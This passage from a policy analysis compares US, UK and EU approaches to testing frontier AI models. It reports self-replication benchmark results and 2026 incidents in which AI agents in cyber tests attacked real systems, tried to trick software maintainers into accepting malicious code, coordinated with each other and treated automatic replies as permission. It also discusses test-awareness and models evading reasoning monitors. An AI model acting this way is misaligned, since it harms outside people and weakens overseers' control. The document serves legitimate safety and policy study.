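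Hickok's main concern is accountability. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives government auditors no role, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA treats companies equally. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that an administration could use its say over trusted partners against companies it dislikes. That fear has some basis, because the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

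The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems could attract the hackers the order is meant to stop.

### What a security framing leaves out

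Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, which works on civil liberties, objects to the choice of risks. He told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and a senior Pentagon official in charge of the Super Intelligence Force presents AI safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. In his view, this framing overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* similarly notes that the June order created no new protections in any of these areas.

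Toh is right about the gap, but the order did not create it. Biden had made tests for discrimination and bias optional, and in 2025 Lutnick left both subjects off CAISI's list. Supporters of the order could also reply that courts, regulators and journalists can deal with many of these harms after release, while a new hacking tool may do its damage in the first week.

That reply holds only if somebody looks for the harms later and the public can see the results. Classifying tests for privacy or discrimination has very little benefit, because publishing them would not help an attacker much. Secrecy makes it harder even to argue for such tests, since people outside government don't know how much time the cyber tests take or what they have found.

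## Autonomy tests and the agent incidents of summer 2026

The cyber benchmark in Trump's June order doesn't cover what a model does without being asked. Less than two months after he signed the order, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) acted against real people and organisations during cyber tests, which the testers had not asked them to do.

Autonomy risk has been the least settled of the three security priorities. UK AISI has tested for it since its first year, but CAISI's instructions stopped mentioning it in 2025.

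### A danger with no attacker

Testers of biological or cyber risks can start with a likely attacker, whom police and intelligence agencies may know something about. With autonomy risks, the danger comes from the model itself, and until recently there were hardly any real cases to study. Secret knowledge therefore gives governments much less of an advantage with autonomy risks than with nuclear weapons.

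Experts also disagree about how the harm would happen. In one account, a model copies itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, and nobody can switch it off. In another, it stays inside the company and sabotages research or weakens security. A tester who believes the first account will check whether a model can rent a server, and one who believes the second will check whether it can hide a fault in a large codebase.

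UK AISI has changed its definition of autonomy. In 2024 the domain included a model's ability to persuade or deceive people, as well as its ability to copy itself online. By May 2025 UK AISI had made human influence a separate domain, and its autonomy team was planning to test whether models could plant weaknesses in an AI developer's code without human monitors noticing.

Testers also need different evidence for what a model can do and for what it tends to do, which this section calls its conduct. One success shows that a model can copy itself. To learn about its conduct, testers have to watch it many times in situations where it could behave well or badly. Even then, a clean record may only mean that the tests didn't include the conditions that would lead it to behave badly.

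### Testing whether a model can copy itself

To map these risks, UK AISI borrowed methods from nuclear power and aviation, according to its research agenda. Engineers in those industries also have to plan for accidents that have never happened. In fault tree analysis, staff start with a disaster and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In system-theoretic process analysis, they look for ways the controls on a system could fail even if every part works. The team then divides a dangerous ability into smaller skills and builds a test for each, often using imitation websites and networks.

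By May 2025 the team had a self-replication benchmark of 50 tasks. In one task, an AI has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) while doing a legitimate job, without another AI noticing.

The institute's published trend covers only part of this work. On 11 of the 20 evaluations in RepliBench, its self-replication benchmark, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, UK AISI reported. The best scores in the third quarter of 2025 varied by stage:

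| Stage | Best score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining a model's weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Setting up a copy on the new computers | 46% |
| Keeping the copy running there | 70% |

If one model had all four scores, and success at one stage did not affect its chances at the next, it would complete the whole sequence about 22% of the time. That figure is probably too high for the real world, because the tasks are simplified and a model would also have to avoid detection at every stage. UK AISI thought current models were unlikely to succeed outside a test.

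The evidence on how models behaved was more reassuring. As of December 2025 the institute knew of no model that had tried to copy itself, or deliberately done badly in a test, without being prompted to. Its staff had used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests for signs of deliberate underperformance, and found none. In a few cases, however, a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. The monitor could read only what the models wrote, so it would have missed a model that underperformed on purpose without writing down its reasons.

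### What private groups did

METR and Apollo Research did much of the other autonomy testing. METR measured how long a task a model could complete by itself, a method UK AISI borrowed for its cyber tests. Apollo focused on how models behave, such as whether they deceive people or work against their instructions.

Developers invited the government testers to run autonomy tests, but nobody formally assigned them this work. In the US, no government body had a clear public duty to do it after June 2025. CAISI continued to work with UK AISI, but when they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026, the assessment they published was about cyber capabilities.

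Private groups have the same difficulty testing conduct as governments. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that models' awareness of tests could make safety evidence unreliable, including evidence about loss of control. It had already declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for this reason. A government that leaves conduct testing to specialists may therefore get no answer before a release.

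### Ten runs out of 122

On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Agents in a routine cyber test had been acting against real targets on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, in 10 of the test's 122 runs.

The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models. Staff had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. The agents did not break out of the sandbox, the closed environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems.

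| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers into approving it, but a maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant.

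Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for Sol. These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. Later agents used earlier agents' material, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

UK AISI partly blamed its own set-up. The task was very hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Staff had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. But some agents behaved the same way even when their instructions were sufficient to solve the task as intended.

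Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real systems. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real targets, but not very well why they tried to deceive people. The other five models did nothing similar in 44 runs, though they may just have been less capable.

It is also unclear whether the agents knew that their targets were real. UK AISI described its evidence on this as mixed. Its staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the first unsanctioned actions had occurred three days earlier, on 25 July.

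### The other incidents

Other testers besides UK AISI had this problem. OpenAI confirmed that agents from one of its internal cyber evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On 4 August, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that UK AISI and another outside tester had found further cases. The security company Irregular said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some models had attacked real systems after its test environments mistakenly gave them internet access.

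Anthropic also had four incidents, all in cyber tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic said that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. So a model may do real damage while it has good reason to think it is in a simulation. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad conduct in a simulation just because the model may have recognised that it was in one.

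### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

In September UK AISI published a test of similar conduct that used only simulated systems. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its task, and in 29.2% of runs it completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

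The two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 completed attacks in 48 runs each, though other numbers of runs are possible. If there were 48 runs each, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

UK AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. This answers part of the objection to the July test, in which nobody had told the agents where to stop.

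Astra often requested permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A test that recorded only whether the models requested permission would have made Astra look the most careful of the three.

OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket sells software security, so it has an interest in publicising such attacks, but it was right that OpenAI's launch announcement gave a more favourable picture than the outside tests did. OpenAI did describe outside tests of this kind in its longer system card.

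Both sets of results could be correct, because the tests gave the models different tasks and conduct seems to depend heavily on the situation. A model may also do better on a test that resembles its training. On 9 September OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which of its conduct tests it had built after training. It added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

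### One test for two domains

The July cyber test wasn't designed to study autonomy, but it produced what UK AISI called its clearest real-world evidence so far of autonomy and deception risks arising without specific prompting. A week earlier, the institute had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The autonomy team had already proposed, in its 2025 agenda, working with the cyber team to test whether a model could break into a developer's systems and steal its own weights. Later cyber tests also gave evidence of autonomous skill. Help Net Security reported that on Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on the earlier ranges.

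This makes autonomy easier to include when a tester has only a few days, because the cyber runs will happen anyway and staff can search the transcripts afterwards for actions outside the task. A body with a purely cyber mandate could do the same without new instructions. An official who wants "demonstrable" risks, the term used in CAISI's mandate, would also find it hard to dismiss an attack on a real software project.

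OpenAI said that for a model as capable as Astra, it must guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Evidence about a model's conduct can therefore affect how a company handles a cyber threshold, even if the company's autonomy thresholds are still exploratory.

A combined test has drawbacks. With the filters off, the result doesn't show how the released product would behave. To study conduct, testers need to state the limits of the task clearly and make sure it can be solved within them. Otherwise, a model that breaks the rules may only have misunderstood them. Staff also have to check how each run succeeded, because an agent that cheats can get a higher cyber score than it deserves.

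Some autonomy risks would never appear on a cyber range because they don't require hacking. For example, an AI research assistant could secretly sabotage safety experiments. UK AISI tests for this in a simulated AI company.

### When the test itself is dangerous

UK AISI stopped all related evaluations on 28 July and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Its incident report gave no date for restarting. On 1 October, the institute published an update on its blog about the new security measures and the work still to do, so the riskiest cyber tests may have been on hold for about two months. Some testing continued in the meantime, probably including the Astra simulations.

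Pauses in testing by developers can affect government testers too. Reuters reported that Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks but its internal evaluations only briefly, and announced on 31 August that outside testing had resumed. Several weeks is longer than most testing windows, so if Anthropic had released a model during the suspension, outside testers might have had no chance to test its cyber skills first.

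UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. Much of this preparation can happen before a model arrives. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Cyber tests looked convenient partly because testers could run a real attack without hurting anyone, which is true only if the test environment is properly closed. Closing it makes the test less realistic, since an ordinary attacker can download tools and look things up. The offline Zero Energy runs may therefore understate what the same models could do with internet access.

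The limits are tightest for the most capable models, which are also the ones governments most need to test. A risk could therefore move down the testing order in practice because nobody can test for it safely, even though officials consider it more urgent than before.

### Before release or during use

Governments could leave a model's conduct to monitoring after release, because testers see the model for a few days in situations they have invented, whereas a developer can see millions of real ones. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This is not independent evidence, because Claude was checking Claude's work, but no outside tester could review so many transcripts in a week.

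Monitoring is especially useful for catching rare behaviour. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, a test with 122 runs would miss it about 89% of the time. If people used the same agent a million times a day, the harmful behaviour would happen about 1,000 times a day.

By contrast, testers can catch common misconduct like Astra's even in a very short testing window, provided that they have built the right situation in advance. If a model completes an attack in 29.2% of runs, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of showing at least one. At Sol's rate of 6.3%, the chance falls to 48%.

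UK AISI had a good idea of what to build because it had already seen an incident. It said that past incidents help testers assess models, but that finding new kinds of failure is still an urgent and unsolved problem. That problem is a reason to keep some monitoring whatever the tests show.

Models' ability to recognise tests is another reason to monitor them in ordinary use, where they are less likely to suspect a test. UK AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results, and testers don't know whether to adjust the score up or down to account for it. It is difficult to hide a test from a model. In an experiment that UK AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside one of its sandboxes worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research timeline, despite measures to prevent this.

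But monitoring finds misconduct only once it has started. In July the agents acted for up to three days before anyone at UK AISI noticed, and malicious code in widely used software could spread far in that time. Monitors can also fail. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, although mostly when it had told them to try. OpenAI had no evidence that they hid reasoning inside ordinary text.

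It is probably better to test for common and severe misconduct before release and rely on monitoring for the rest. Both would have to start earlier than they usually do now, because the incidents happened in tests with the normal filters off, and a developer's own staff may use a model under similar conditions for months before its public release. A government can help with monitoring without watching every conversation. For example, UK AISI has a team that attacks the monitors AI companies use internally to find ways around them, and that work doesn't depend on a particular launch date.

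Testing depends on access, and UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September. About a month earlier, the institute had linked 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5. According to Kelly, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to the new model.

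## The European Union's legal list of risks

Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI because the institute had no legal right to it. The European Union's regulator, the AI Office within the European Commission, has legal powers over AI models, but the EU expects developers to do most of the testing. Under the EU's AI Act, developers test first, against a list of risks drawn up in advance. The AI Office checks their work and can run its own tests.

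### Four risks for every signatory

*Article 55* of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for "systemic risks" and reduce any they find. The definition covers serious effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the risk is specific to very capable models. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage by the European Commission, mentions weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, but also discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy.

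That is too broad to plan tests from, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that every company signing it must assess:

| Risk | Wording in the Code | In CAISI's 2025 mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents" | Biosecurity and chemical weapons only |
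| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Not named |
| Cyber offence | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | Not named |

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as discrimination and harm to privacy, public mental health or the environment. For these, the company decides whether its model poses a systemic risk. If it does, the company must normally define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. If tiers don't suit the risk, the company can use other criteria but must justify them. For the four named risks, it must use tiers.

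A company therefore can't use the difficulty of measuring manipulation as a reason to drop it, as it could under a voluntary threshold framework. But the rule doesn't make manipulation easier to measure. The policy OpenAI wrote for regulators in 2026 still had no firm tiers for it.

The Code is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

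### Why manipulation is on the list

The American mandates were about national security, so an official working under one would have to explain how a persuasive chatbot threatens national security. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and one of its recitals lists harm to democratic processes as a systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues use the same reasoning. They define manipulation as targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, and warn that it could undermine democracy and people's rights.

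Politics probably mattered too. Lutnick complained about "censorship" when he gave CAISI its mandate, and a government test of what changes people's opinions could easily attract the same complaint.

But the Act's concern for rights doesn't fully explain the list, because the recital also mentions discrimination, which isn't one of the four listed risks. The Code's criteria for a systemic risk may explain the omission. The risk must be specific to highly capable models, and it counts for more if it grows with capability, develops quickly or is hard to reverse. Persuasiveness may well increase with capability, whereas much weaker models already give biased answers. The UK institute's 2025 criteria also counted against bias, although the institute kept human influence as a research area.

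The other three risks are close to the British and American priorities, which is partly deliberate. Both the recital and the Code refer to "international approaches", so the EU's list is not independent evidence that these are the worst dangers.

### Who tests, and when

Under the Code, the work on a new model goes roughly like this:

1. **During development.** The company runs quick, often automated tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.
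2. **Before release.** It carries out a full assessment. For each risk it works out how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back, then assesses it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this must continue until every identified risk is acceptable.
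3. **Also before release.** Independent outside evaluators test the model. They should get enough time and access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.
4. **At release.** The company gives the AI Office a report with its reasons for going ahead, its test results and any available reports from the outside evaluators.
5. **After release.** The company monitors how people use the model. If the model is among its most capable, it normally updates the report at least every six months.

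A company can skip the outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early and couldn't appoint any, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. For the second exemption, the model must, among other things, score no higher than the assessed model on quick benchmarks, which can miss dangers. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, though a smaller one might.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the requirement for outside evaluation and points out that many companies' published model descriptions contain no safety tests. However, the developer chooses the evaluators, and the Code does not require any of them to be a government tester.

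Every signatory to the Code must assess nuclear risk, but OpenAI says nobody can study it fully outside a classified setting. The Code lets companies use substitute tests in place of classified material and black out parts of their reports when national security laws require it. Since secret knowledge matters more for nuclear risk than for the other risks, the AI Office may learn the least about it.

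### When the AI Office can test a model itself

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had three powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as a sequence. It can demand information, then evaluate a model, then require measures such as restricting the model's availability.

The European Commission's *Article 92* sets the conditions for an evaluation. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can then evaluate a model only if the developer's information isn't enough to show that it is complying with the Act, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The office can request access through the developer's software interface or to source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The request must include a deadline and the fines for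 refusing. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but that power isn't in the text of Article 92. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

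Officials and legislators disagree about what this means. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replies that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if developers "experience a loss of control" that affects the EU's market. Even on his reading, the Commission could act during testing only after something had gone wrong, so a routine pre-deployment test like UK AISI's would probably still need the developer's consent.

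### Contracts for each risk

The AI Office is buying many of its tests. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help worth €9,080,000 in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The sums for the first five lots come from a procurement consultant's forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, and the sixth is what remains of the total:

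| Lot | Value |
|---|---|
| CBRN | €1.8 million |
| Cyber offence | €2.0 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing AI agents | About €1.1 million |

The fifth lot is for broader social risks, which are not among the Code's four. The Commission divided the money fairly evenly, with the largest of the five risk lots less than twice the smallest. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, called only for cyber tests. But the sums are a poor guide to which risk the Commission thinks is worst, because some tests cost much more than others. The sums also predate Claude Mythos Preview.

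Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors are to hold workshops on how each of the five risks could lead to harm and propose thresholds for each. They must then build tests that only the Commission can see, which should make it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. The Commission can also order red-teaming or uplift studies when it needs them. It is preparing for all five risks, so it could wait until a model raises concerns before deciding which to examine closely.

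The first lot went to a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The group will produce descriptions of possible threats, benchmarks and assessments of the most advanced models, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, another member, will develop the biological tests and already had a contract with CAISI for similar work (SecureBio, 2026). Shared expertise could make European and American results easier to compare, but if SecureBio overlooks a dangerous step, both governments may miss it.

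### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered model safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright.

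The safety requests were about how companies manage risk, and the published accounts don't single out biology, cyber or manipulation. Mondaq describes an evaluation under Article 92 as a possible next step if the answers are insufficient.

The office has few people for such work. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the AI safety unit at more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. So cyber may be the easiest of the four risks for the office to test without contractors. In July the AI Office (2026) was recruiting technology specialists for its enforcement teams. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, Mätzler reports.

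The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

### What can wait until after release

If developers have a legal duty to test for a risk, a government might reasonably spend less of its own time on that risk before release. A government tester who waits until after release has no launch date to meet and could run a trial like the eight-week laboratory one with novices. The tester would also examine the version people use instead of an early one.

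The second advantage is that the AI Office can demand access once it has legal grounds, and a company that refuses risks a fine, whereas UK AISI needs to keep developers' goodwill. The delay over Mythos shows a limit to this power, since a European fine can do little about an order from the American government.

The third is evidence from real use. The Code requires companies to report serious incidents within deadlines that start when they learn of their model's involvement. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. Companies must also give some independent researchers free access to released models, unless the model counts as similarly safe. They generally can't delay publication of those researchers' findings for more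 than 30 business days.

The main drawback of waiting is that the government has little independent evidence at release. The company's report is due by the day of release, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith. Meanwhile, the company must send a shorter version that gives its reasons for going ahead but doesn't have to include the full test results.

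Suppose the office receives the full report on the last permitted day, sees a problem and starts its own tests. Even if consulting the board and getting access took no time, tests lasting the Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days would not give a result until 35 business days, or seven weeks, after release. In that time, criminals could do a great deal of damage with a new hacking tool.

In week eight the company could still add a filter to a closed model or withdraw it, but nobody could recall the copies of an open-weight one. Tests of open-weight models for biological weapons and hacking therefore need to come before release. The law is least useful for these tests because the AI Office's power to test unreleased models is disputed. Meta and DeepSeek, which have both released open-weight models, also haven't signed the Code. The Act's duties can still apply to them, but they haven't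 committed to the Code's list of four risks or to its rules on outside evaluators.

Manipulation is the risk best suited to testing after release, because most of the evidence comes from how people use a model. A company can look for accounts that produce thousands of political messages, and researchers can track where the messages go. A laboratory study before release would probably miss much of this evidence.

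The usual argument for waiting, that the harm builds up slowly enough for a government to respond, is weaker before an election because the date is fixed. If a developer releases a very persuasive model five weeks before a national vote, a test result in week seven comes too late. The Code's definition also covers manipulation of a few powerful people, which might never show up in figures on millions of users. A short test before release could cover both cases by measuring how persuasive the model is in conversation and whether it agrees to help deceive a named official. Testers could leave the slower effects on the public to monitoring.
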